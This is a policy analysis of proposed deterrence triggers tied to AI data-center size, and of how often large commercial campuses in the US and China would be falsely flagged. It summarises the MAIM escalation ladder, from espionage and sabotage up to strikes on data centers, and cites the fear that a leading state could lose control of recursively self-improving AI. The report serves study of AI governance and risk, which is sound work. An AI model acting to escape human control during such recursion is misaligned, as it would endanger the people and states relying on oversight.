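# Commercial AI data centers and false positives in cluster-size deterrence triggers

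## What a cluster-size trigger is and why commercial data centers matter to it

A cluster-size trigger is a proposed deterrence rule under which a government would announce that it may act against a foreign AI project once the project's data center, a building or group of buildings full of computers, passes a stated size. The limit could be a number of AI chips or an amount of electrical power. The idea is part of a wider debate about whether the United States and China could deter each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Size gets attention in that debate because a foreign government can see a large building from orbit but cannot see what software runs inside it. But technology companies now build very large data centers for ordinary business, and a rule based on size would apply to those too.

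### Deterrence and its parts

To deter someone is to attach a cost to an action so that it becomes less attractive. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, illustrates the parts with Taiwan. The forbidden act is a Chinese invasion. The trigger, the observed fact that would set off a response, is the start of a large-scale attack. The threatened response includes possible American military intervention and severe economic costs. (Writers on the subject usually call the limit itself a red line.)

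Deterrence also needs an often unspoken assurance that the deterrer will leave alone any party that stays within the limit. A rival who expects punishment either way gains nothing by holding back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr bases an alternative to threats of preventive war on assurance, mutual restraint, and resilience.

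MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. The rival must be unable to commit the forbidden act without crossing the red line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and state it clearly. The rival must believe that the deterrer has the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the expected gain, and the rival must respond to incentives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a shorter list, in which red lines should be monitorable, clearly communicated and related to an unwanted action.

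Neither list includes the requirement that nobody crosses the line *without* committing the forbidden act, which is the converse of MIRI's first condition. The omission hardly matters for Taiwan, because the trigger and the forbidden act are practically the same event. But a line based on a building's size could pass all seven of MIRI's tests and still be crossed by parties who have done nothing forbidden, which would make the assurance worthless to them.

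### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known scheme of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

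*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the deterrence scheme, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. They would also have to fear that the leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies too.

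*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, questions whether a lead would be worth so much. It concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring dominance. In its account, a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a tolerable cost, and sometimes could not. This weakens the first step of MAIM but doesn't remove it, because the scheme needs only that governments *fear* a decisive lead, and they can fear one on thin evidence.

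Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised a more specific objection. They asked why either the United States or China would pull decisively ahead in AI when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer with intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AI systems design the next generation, whereas today AI assists human researchers. A country that reached this stage first might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. Hendrycks and Khoja also connect recursion with loss of control, because human oversight would be weakest during the same period.

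For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see such a project and stop it. Hendrycks and his coauthors think rivals can do both. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to put underground easily, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says satellites would easily observe a large national project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI labs have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

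The responses then rise in order:

- espionage against developers and their facilities
- covert sabotage
- overt sabotage, such as open cyberattacks
- physical attack on data centers
- attacks on many data centers at once, and threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI

Gradual escalation gives the rival a chance to back down at each stage. The authors write that they are not advocating attacks. They expect states to act against threatening projects anyway, and they want both sides to understand the sequence beforehand.

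Most of this ladder is what strategists call deterrence by denial, in which the rival holds back because it expects its project to fail. Toward the top it becomes deterrence by punishment, in which the rival would suffer elsewhere even if the project succeeded. MAIM also differs from its nuclear model in timing. A nuclear deterrer retaliates after an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state under MAIM acts preemptively, whenever it perceives a project as an imminent threat. The decision to attack therefore depends on perception, and a state that misreads a project attacks someone who has done it no harm.

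### Where size enters

In MAIM, size explains why a project is visible and vulnerable, but it does not define the forbidden act. MIRI observes that *Superintelligence Strategy* never defines its red line precisely, and quotes an example Hendrycks later gave on X, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. That example describes an activity, not a cluster size. The chips that would do this research can also answer customers' questions, and nothing about the building has to change when the research starts.

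*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for ways to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use, to reduce the risk of "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services." Its scheme does not depend on a published number. A size threshold, meaning a stated amount of computing or electrical power at one site above which a state says it may respond, would be an addition to it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, which rivals can reduce by talking to each other.

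The pressure to add a cluster-size trigger comes mostly from people who want the line drawn earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that the parties to a moratorium on frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In *Refining MAIM*, his colleagues object that a line at recursion leaves almost no margin for error and that outsiders could hardly monitor it. They suggest drawing it earlier, for example at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in data centers. The second option amounts to a size threshold with no number specified.

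*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

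Using that number as a trigger outside the agreement would be a mistake. Under the draft, a company may run a data center far above the limit so long as inspectors can check what the chips are doing, so the threshold determines which data centers get inspected. A state acting alone against an unwilling rival would have no inspectors, and could learn from the threshold only that a site is large. The owner of a harmless site would have no obvious way to show that it is harmless.

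### What governments have said

A limited search, which did not cover official American or Chinese documents, found no government that has publicly made the size of a data center grounds for attack. It did find think-tank proposals, an angry reply from Chinese state media, and one wartime threat that at first looks like a size trigger but is not one.

CNAS, which is outside government, recommends that Washington run an exercise to learn under what conditions and by what means it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The conditions therefore remain undefined. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* made the report sound like a call for air raids, though the passages it quotes describe missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattack. A Chinese opinion piece, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*,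 responded fiercely, calling the targets civilian infrastructure and warning of what would follow if any country's supercomputers or power grids could count as a strategic threat. The column is not Chinese policy, but it suggests how a country might react to a published threshold that its commercial sites exceeded.

The closest thing to a state threat against a large AI site came from Iran. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video on April 3, 2026, with satellite imagery of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Guards had named the campus as a potential target. The threat was conditional on the United States carrying out its own threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities,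 not on how many chips the campus held or what they were for.

Iranian drones had already struck commercial Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf on March 1. Asia Society reports that the strikes damaged two data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, causing outages in banking and business software. Small Wars Journal reports that the disruption also affected payment and ride-hailing services and lasted more than 24 hours. A mistaken strike under a cluster-size trigger would disrupt services like these.

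### Two campuses from above

A campus is a group of nearby data center buildings with a common owner or operator, whether or not they are networked together. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job, and a campus may hold one cluster or several. TechSpot describes Stargate UAE as a 1-gigawatt cluster inside a planned campus of 5 gigawatts and ten square miles. That description leaves unclear whether a full gigawatt of chips will be able to work on one job, so a cluster threshold and a campus threshold could classify the site differently. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling, and is always less than what the whole site can draw. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips for the first 200 megawatts. By chip count, that first phase alone would be more than six thousand times the MIRI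 team's limit of 16.

Suppose two campuses in the same country each have a gigawatt of IT power. A hyperscaler, which is a firm such as Amazon or Alibaba that runs very large data centers for its own services and for customers, builds the first to serve a chatbot. A government builds the second to run an intelligence recursion in a bid for dominance. Both need long halls, heavy electrical equipment, extensive cooling and many thousands of similar chips. A satellite image can show the halls and the cooling but not what the chips are computing, and a threshold of one gigawatt flags both campuses. The hyperscaler could also turn its site over to the government's purpose later without altering the buildings.

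The flag on the chatbot campus is a false positive because the campus is not the kind of project the threat is meant to stop. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives a similar example. In this scenario, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington set sabotage plans in motion, and China may retaliate.

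Whether a flag is false depends on what the deterrer wants to stop. If it wants to stop intelligence recursion, a company that trains an ordinary commercial model on a huge cluster is a false positive. Scher and colleagues want to stop all large-scale training of general AI models, so they would count the same company as a true positive. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a site and still disagree about whether the flag was false.

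A miss is the opposite error, in which the trigger fails to flag a project that the threat exists to stop. Arnold points to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than frontier models in the United States, as a sign that better algorithms can substitute for size. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes another possible cause of misses, distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large job over many small clusters, each below the limit. As one remedy, it considers lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. A lower limit would also cause a state watching from outside to flag more commercial sites.

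## Choosing what to measure and how exactly it can be measured

A government that wants a size threshold must choose what to measure before it chooses a number. Five quantities are plausible: IT power, chip count in H100 equivalents, peak operations per second, floor area and cost. Ideally the quantity would be visible from outside and closely tied to what the hardware could do, but none of the five is both.

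| Measure | What an outsider can see | What an outsider must infer |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | Cooling units, backup generators, substations | How much heat each unit removes, and how much of the power reaches the computers |
| Chip count in H100e | Very little, apart from what owners announce | The model and number of chips |
| Peak operations per second | Very little | The same, plus which number format to count |
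| Floor area | The outline of every roof | How densely the owner packs the halls |
| Cost | Land, buildings, some company statements | The price of the chips and servers |

Floor area is the easiest thing to measure and the least informative. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, puts xAI's Memphis-area buildings at about 2.6 million square feet for roughly a gigawatt of computing. The first building was a closed appliance factory, so its floor area existed before xAI installed 100,000 H100 chips there in 122 days.

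Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organization sizes data centers, and is the most detailed public method for estimating the other quantities. It derives cost from power, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. A cost threshold built this way is a power threshold converted to dollars, with added uncertainty about prices. H100 equivalents (H100e) and peak operations per second are also the same measure in different units, because Epoch calculates H100e by dividing a site's peak operations per second by that of a single H100.

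That leaves power and computing capacity as the serious candidates. The two flag different sites because chips differ in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's figures from late 2026, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100 equivalents against 1,019,000).

A power threshold also has to specify which kind of power it counts. For operators other than hyperscalers, Epoch AI normally puts total facility power at 1.4 times IT power, which would give Abilene about 1,150 megawatts. A rule that said only "one gigawatt" would therefore flag Abilene if it were applied to total facility power, but not if it were applied to IT power. Even careful analysts change the base they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a cost of $44 billion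 per gigawatt of server power. IT power is about 1.14 times server power, so that older figure equals roughly $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the newer base. Almost all of the apparent price cut comes from this change of unit.

### From a news report to a number

Epoch AI first finds data centers through company announcements, news outlets, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. It learned of Amazon sites in Mississippi from *The New York Times*, for example. Its analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

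The resulting database covers, by its own estimate, 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. A government with its own satellites and informants could presumably find more. But many of the database's leads begin with publicity, which a secret project would avoid.

Next comes the cooling equipment. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so the capacity to remove heat limits how much hardware a building can run. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the capacity of each unit, and the formula is:

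IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard three gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton, and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow is equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

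The method depends on recognizing the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Floor area can therefore still serve as a check on other estimates. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, yet one such data center can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space.

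Permits and company disclosures fill some of the gaps. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the number of generators and their capacity. Operators have often installed enough backup power to cover peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less, so a generator count can understate a site's power demand.

Owners can also overstate a cluster's size. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reports that in January 2026 Musk called his company's Colossus 2 site in Memphis the industry's first gigawatt-scale training cluster. Epoch AI (2026) put the site at 239 megawatts of IT power on January 13, a few days before the announcement. A state that used a one-gigawatt threshold and relied on Musk's claim would have flagged the site at about a quarter of that power. Overstating capacity attracts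 investors today, but under a published gigawatt threshold it could attract sabotage, so owners would have reason to understate instead.

Dates are also partly estimated. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and waits longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. In one entry for Abilene, its analysts cited fewer cars outside as one reason for judging that "Building 3 and 4" were still ramping up. An error of a few weeks can matter near a threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and a later Epoch AI figure is 1,246 megawatts.

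The last step converts power to computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the processors, memory, networking and other equipment that surround the AI chips. If the owner has not disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from which firms own which chips, assuming that chips go into service a quarter after they are sold. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each gives operations per second, and dividing by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the 8-bit peak of one H100, gives H100e. An example entry for Abilene in Epoch AI's documentation has 5.04 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 254,674 H100e. The digits in the H100e figure come from the division, not from a count of chips, and the figure carries any errors in the power estimate or about the chips.

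When the analysts know the number and type of chips, they calculate power from the chips rather than the other way around. They trust this method more, but they can seldom use it.

### How often a reading lands on the wrong side

Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site's true IT power is 800 megawatts, about 80% of estimates should therefore fall between about 570 and 1,120 megawatts.

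Calculating the chance of crossing a threshold also requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. A natural choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio of the reading to the true value follows a bell curve. A reading 1.4 times too high is then as likely as one 1.4 times too low. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 megawatts and the readings don't tend to run high or low.

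- **The spread.** The natural logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336. In a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is 0.336 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.263.
- **A site of 800 megawatts.** To cross the threshold, the reading must be too high by a factor of at least 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, which is 0.85 standard deviations. The chance of an error that large in that direction is about 20%.
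- **A site of 1,200 megawatts.** To fall below the threshold, the reading must be too low by a factor of at least 1,200 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2. The logarithm is 0.182, or 0.69 standard deviations, and the chance is about 24%.

The 20% figure is more serious for deterrence because it damages the assurance that staying below the line is safe. A firm that deliberately stopped at 800 megawatts, well short of the line, would still have a one-in-five chance of being measured as over it. These false positives add to those that would occur even with perfect measurement, when large commercial sites exceed the threshold.

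A safety margin reduces false positives only by increasing the number of missed violations. If the deterrer acted only on readings above 1,230 megawatts, the 800-megawatt site would have about a 5% chance of a false positive, but the 1,200-megawatt site, which is over the limit, would be missed more than half the time.

Better evidence helps more, because averaging four wholly independent estimates with the same spread would halve the standard deviation and lower the two chances to roughly 4% and 8%. Real sources are rarely that independent, and they disagree. Epoch AI has six sources for Abilene's facility power, which range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and its analysts settled on 147.

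The evidence that the factor of 1.4 is reliable is decent but limited. In the two cases where the analysts obtained a true cooling capacity, their model was almost exactly right, and its predictions were between 77% and 118% of other reference values. However, they tuned the model on that same reference data, so the good fit is weaker evidence of its accuracy. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could differ from the model's estimate by as much as a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though the analysts have not seen errors that large in practice.

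The figure also comes from a set of mostly American sites, whose owners were not trying to hide them from an attacker. Countries differ in how much permit information they publish, and in China a building often covers the substation. An American analyst using only open sources should expect larger errors for a Chinese campus than for a Texan one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

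### Campus and cluster in practice

Even an exact power reading would describe a campus, but the danger a threshold is meant to catch comes from what a cluster can do. Epoch AI counts whole campuses, whether or not their buildings are networked together, with a rule of thumb that the buildings are less than 10 kilometers apart. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) use a narrower boundary in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, requiring a single contiguous campus.

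The choice of boundary can decide whether a site gets flagged. The newsletter that measured the Colossus buildings treats them as one cluster, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists the first site separately, with 340 megawatts of IT power. In early November 2026, Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and the two sites together had 1,286, so a one-gigawatt threshold would have flagged them only if they were counted as one cluster. They had the same owner, but Anthropic had agreed in May to use all of Colossus 1's capacity, so the combined figure did not measure one firm's project.

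A campus can also provide less usable computing than its size suggests. The published figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An observer who measured the electricity a site drew would therefore get a lower number than one who counted its cooling units. Epoch AI also cautions that a whole data center may not be used for a single training run, since an operator can run many jobs at once or divide the site among customers.

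Distributed training also creates the opposite mismatch. A trade-press article, OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, calls Google a master of training across several data centers, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push more companies to do the same.

### The American reporting threshold of 2023

One government has written a legal definition of a cluster. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered machines that met three conditions:

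- they stood together in a single data center
- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them
- they had a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI

The number of H100s needed to reach the order's threshold depends on the precision, meaning how many bits each number takes up. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify this. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. NVIDIA lists a peak for the H100 of 3,958 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in 16-bit. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* notes that they halve without it.

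| How one counts | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed to reach 10<sup>20</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.958 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 25,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 51,000 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 101,000 |

The middle row matches the usual definition of H100e. The last row agrees with Pilz and colleagues, who estimate that the original Colossus, with 200,000 chips, performs 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> 16-bit operations per second. A single legal number thus covers a fourfold range of cluster sizes. With Pilz and colleagues' allowance for servers and networking, 51,000 H100s need about 72 megawatts of IT power, less than a tenth of what Abilene has now.

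In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). The rule excluded sparsity, which removes the top row, but still did not specify a precision. It also raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single data center, so two campuses with a fast enough link might have counted as one cluster. The department thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time. President Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

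The order's definition is much closer to the concern than a campus boundary is, because it depends on whether the machines can work together. But the order relied on owners to report their own equipment. Satellite images of roofs and cooling units don't show how fast the cables inside are, so a foreign government that adopted the same wording would need inspectors, informants or intercepted documents to apply it. Without them, it would again have to estimate the size of the campus.

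## Counting the commercial campuses above each threshold in the United States and China

When the US Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for large clusters in September 2024, two sites in Epoch AI's data exceeded roughly 51,000 H100e, the rule's limit under an 8-bit count without sparsity. They were Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, and Colossus 1 in Memphis. By June 11, 2026, 34 sites exceeded it. A government that had published 51,000 H100e as a deterrence threshold in 2024 would have been threatening 17 times as many sites by then, and nearly all of the new ones belonged to technology companies.

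### Sites above each threshold

Epoch AI's June 2026 table estimates each site's computing capacity on a series of dates. The count for a given day uses each site's latest estimate up to that day and leaves out a duplicate entry for Google's Omaha campus labeled as a test. For late November 2026, 21 of the sites above 100,000 H100e have newer estimates, and the count uses the June estimates for the other 14.

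| Date | 100,000 H100e or more | 250,000 or more | 500,000 or more | 1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 1 (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of June 2025 | 5 (US) | 1 (US) | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 12 (11 US, 1 China) | 5 (US) | 0 | 0 |
| June 11, 2026 | 25 (23 US, 1 China, 1 Malaysia) | 9 (8 US, 1 Malaysia) | 4 (US) | 0 |
| Late November 2026 | about 35 (33 US, 1 China, 1 Malaysia) | 12 (11 US, 1 Malaysia) | 6 (US) | 2 (US) |

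In Epoch AI's June data, the only Chinese site above 100,000 H100e was Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, at about 130,000. Epoch AI cut that estimate to 32,000 in July, as its *Alibaba Zhangbei* shows. It later added a campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has held 123,000 H100e since December 2025. Anyone who had acted on the June data would therefore have picked the wrong Chinese site. The table uses Ulanqab for all three dates.

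The rise from 25 to about 35 sites since June overstates how much companies built in those months. Five of the ten American sites added to the list were missing from the June table altogether, including the 210,000-H100e Virginia campus in Epoch AI's *Google Bristow*. The latest satellite image of the 167,000-H100e campus in Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* dates from January 2026, so at least some of these buildings were standing well before the June count. About half of the increase may therefore reflect better searching.

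The database also covers less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026, across 86 sites, and the list had grown to 99 sites by late November. Doubling every count would be the wrong correction, because the missing computing power could be in a few more giant campuses or in thousands of server rooms. The largest sites are the hardest to overlook, so the counts at 500,000 and 1 million are probably more complete than the count at 100,000.

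The inclusion rule also affects the count at the bottom of the range. Epoch AI generally lists an American site only if it will have about 100 megawatts of IT power when finished. With recent Nvidia chips, 100 megawatts supports around 115,000 H100e, so the database can miss a site that passes 100,000 H100e on slightly less power. Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* covers a campus with 87 megawatts and an estimate that rounds to 100,000 H100e. Dividing the campus's operations per second by those of one H100 gives about 99,500, so the table leaves it out. The table includes Google's Papillion campus, at 101,000 H100e, although such estimates are not nearly precise enough to separate the two.

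### How fast a threshold ages

Colossus 1 passed 100,000 H100e in September 2024. In June 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle campus became the first to pass 250,000, and within a year nine sites were above that threshold. New Carlisle was also the first to pass 500,000, in March 2026.

On June 11, 2026, every known site was below a threshold of 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates an expansion of the second Memphis site, from 556,000 to 1,112,000 H100e, to June 15. By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 and Stargate Abilene at 1,019,000. Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, so a government choosing the threshold in June could have known that a site would soon exceed it.

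Cottier (2026) calculates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Epoch AI puts the doubling time for the record in IT power at ten months. Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips are improving. If both trends hold, computing power per megawatt doubles about every 23 months. A limit set in megawatts therefore becomes outdated more slowly than one set in H100e, but a site that stays under the megawatt limit can do more computing each year.

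These rates give a rough idea of how high a threshold would need to be to stay above ordinary construction:

Threshold needed = current record × 2<sup>(months it must last ÷ doubling time)</sup>

With Colossus 2 as the current record, at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, the results are as follows.

| The threshold must last | In computing capacity | In IT power |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.8 million H100e | 2.9 gigawatts |
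| Two years | 16 million H100e | 6.6 gigawatts |

The two-year figures are extrapolated from a little over two years of data, and growth could slow if money, power or chips run short. But the calculation shows how large a margin a fixed threshold would need. A government that wanted to double its threshold whenever the record doubled would have to publish a new one about every seven months, and each time it would be telling its rival that the previous danger level had been harmless after all.

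### What companies plan through 2028

Based on Epoch AI's projections, ten sites should hold at least a million H100e by the end of 2028. The table uses the June projection for each site unless a newer one is available.

| Site | Companies | Expected H100e | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 4.1 million | Early 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | No chip owner or user named in June | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
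| Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | G42, OpenAI | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.8 million | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, Anthropic | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| Abilene expansion | Microsoft | 1.5 million | November 2027 |
| Google Fort Wayne | Google | 1.4 million | April 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1.2 million | Third quarter of 2028 |
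| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, OpenAI | 1.0 million | Already there |

Nine of the ten are in the United States, one is in the United Arab Emirates, and none is in China. Two more American sites very likely belong on the list, though Epoch AI projects their final size in power rather than in H100e. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico to reach 1,750. With the chips that Colossus 2 uses, either would hold well over a million H100e.

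Not all of the June projections have held. They had three sites reaching about a million H100e by the start of November 2026. Colossus 2 and Abilene did, but Prometheus did not. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, from October, put it at 536,000 and moved the million mark to 2028, although the June table had listed it at 760,000 in May and the late November figure is 770,000. QTS Cedar Rapids was due to reach 990,000 in mid-November, but it is not on the late November list of the five largest sites, the smallest of which is at 769,000.

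*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), by the industry analysts at Uptime Institute, applies a harsher discount. It predicts that developers will build half of all proposed data centers above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only a quarter of the planned power will end up in use. That estimate includes proposals that exist only on paper. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, so a larger share of its sites should reach their planned power. Even if half of the eight sites still short of a million never reached it, six sites would be above that threshold.

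Delays do slow growth. Hyperion's 4.1 million H100e would make it 2.8 times as large as Colossus 2 is now, whereas the seven-month trend would put the record at 6 or 7 million by early 2028. Cottier expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. The slowdown may be smaller than it appears, because companies can take a site from empty land to operation in less than two years, so construction may not have started on some of the sites that will hold the record in late 2028. For a government setting a threshold, though, slower growth would delay the crossing by only months. Two known projects would still exceed a limit of 3 million H100e, twice the current record, within about 15 months.

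### The evidence that these campuses are commercial

At all 33 American sites above 100,000 H100e, the chips have a named corporate owner. A trigger set at that threshold would flag 12 sites for Google alone, nine for Meta, four for Microsoft and three for Amazon. It would also flag two for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk's AI company, one for Oracle, and one each for CoreWeave and Fluidstack, two firms that rent out AI chips.

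Many of these owners are landlords. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses six of the sites, which belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack. OpenAI uses five, four owned by Microsoft and one by Oracle. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with tenants including Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. This looks like an ordinary rental market. Because tenants use several campuses, the size of one campus is also a poor measure of a developer's total computing power.

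Some of the best evidence comes from companies' disclosures to investors. Epoch AI estimated the size of Colossus 2 partly from SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and a later expansion of at least 220,000 more. A government secretly seeking dominance would be unlikely to publish such details.

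The sites also look like products of routine construction. Epoch AI's *Meta Rosemount* and *Meta Temple* describe campuses in Minnesota and Texas, each with 178 megawatts of IT power. At the Texas site, Meta had demolished a half-built conventional data center to build its newer AI design. Epoch AI bases its estimates for several Meta sites partly on their resemblance to buildings it already knows. Its *Meta Cheyenne* covers a Wyoming campus of 173,000 H100e that will be the company's 21st American data center. Meta builds the same hall repeatedly, and each copy would set off a 100,000-H100e trigger by itself.

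Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier 0.7%. It also finds that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Established businesses cover most of this spending, but the companies are also building beyond what those businesses bring in because they expect future demand. An outside analyst who compared campuses with their owners' current sales might wrongly conclude that ordinary business could not explain several of the largest campuses.

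The shift to private ownership is recent. Pilz and colleagues found that industry's share of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025. A size threshold written in 2019 would have covered many government and university machines, but one written now would cover mostly company machines.

Commercial ownership is good evidence that a building has an ordinary business purpose, but weaker evidence of what runs inside it. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* lists Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, as the possible user of an Oklahoma campus of 637,000 H100e, and labels the identification of the user as speculation.

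### China's largest known campuses

The premise that ordinary firms build sites as large as any threshold is clearly true for the United States but much less certain for China. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's data has about a twelfth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

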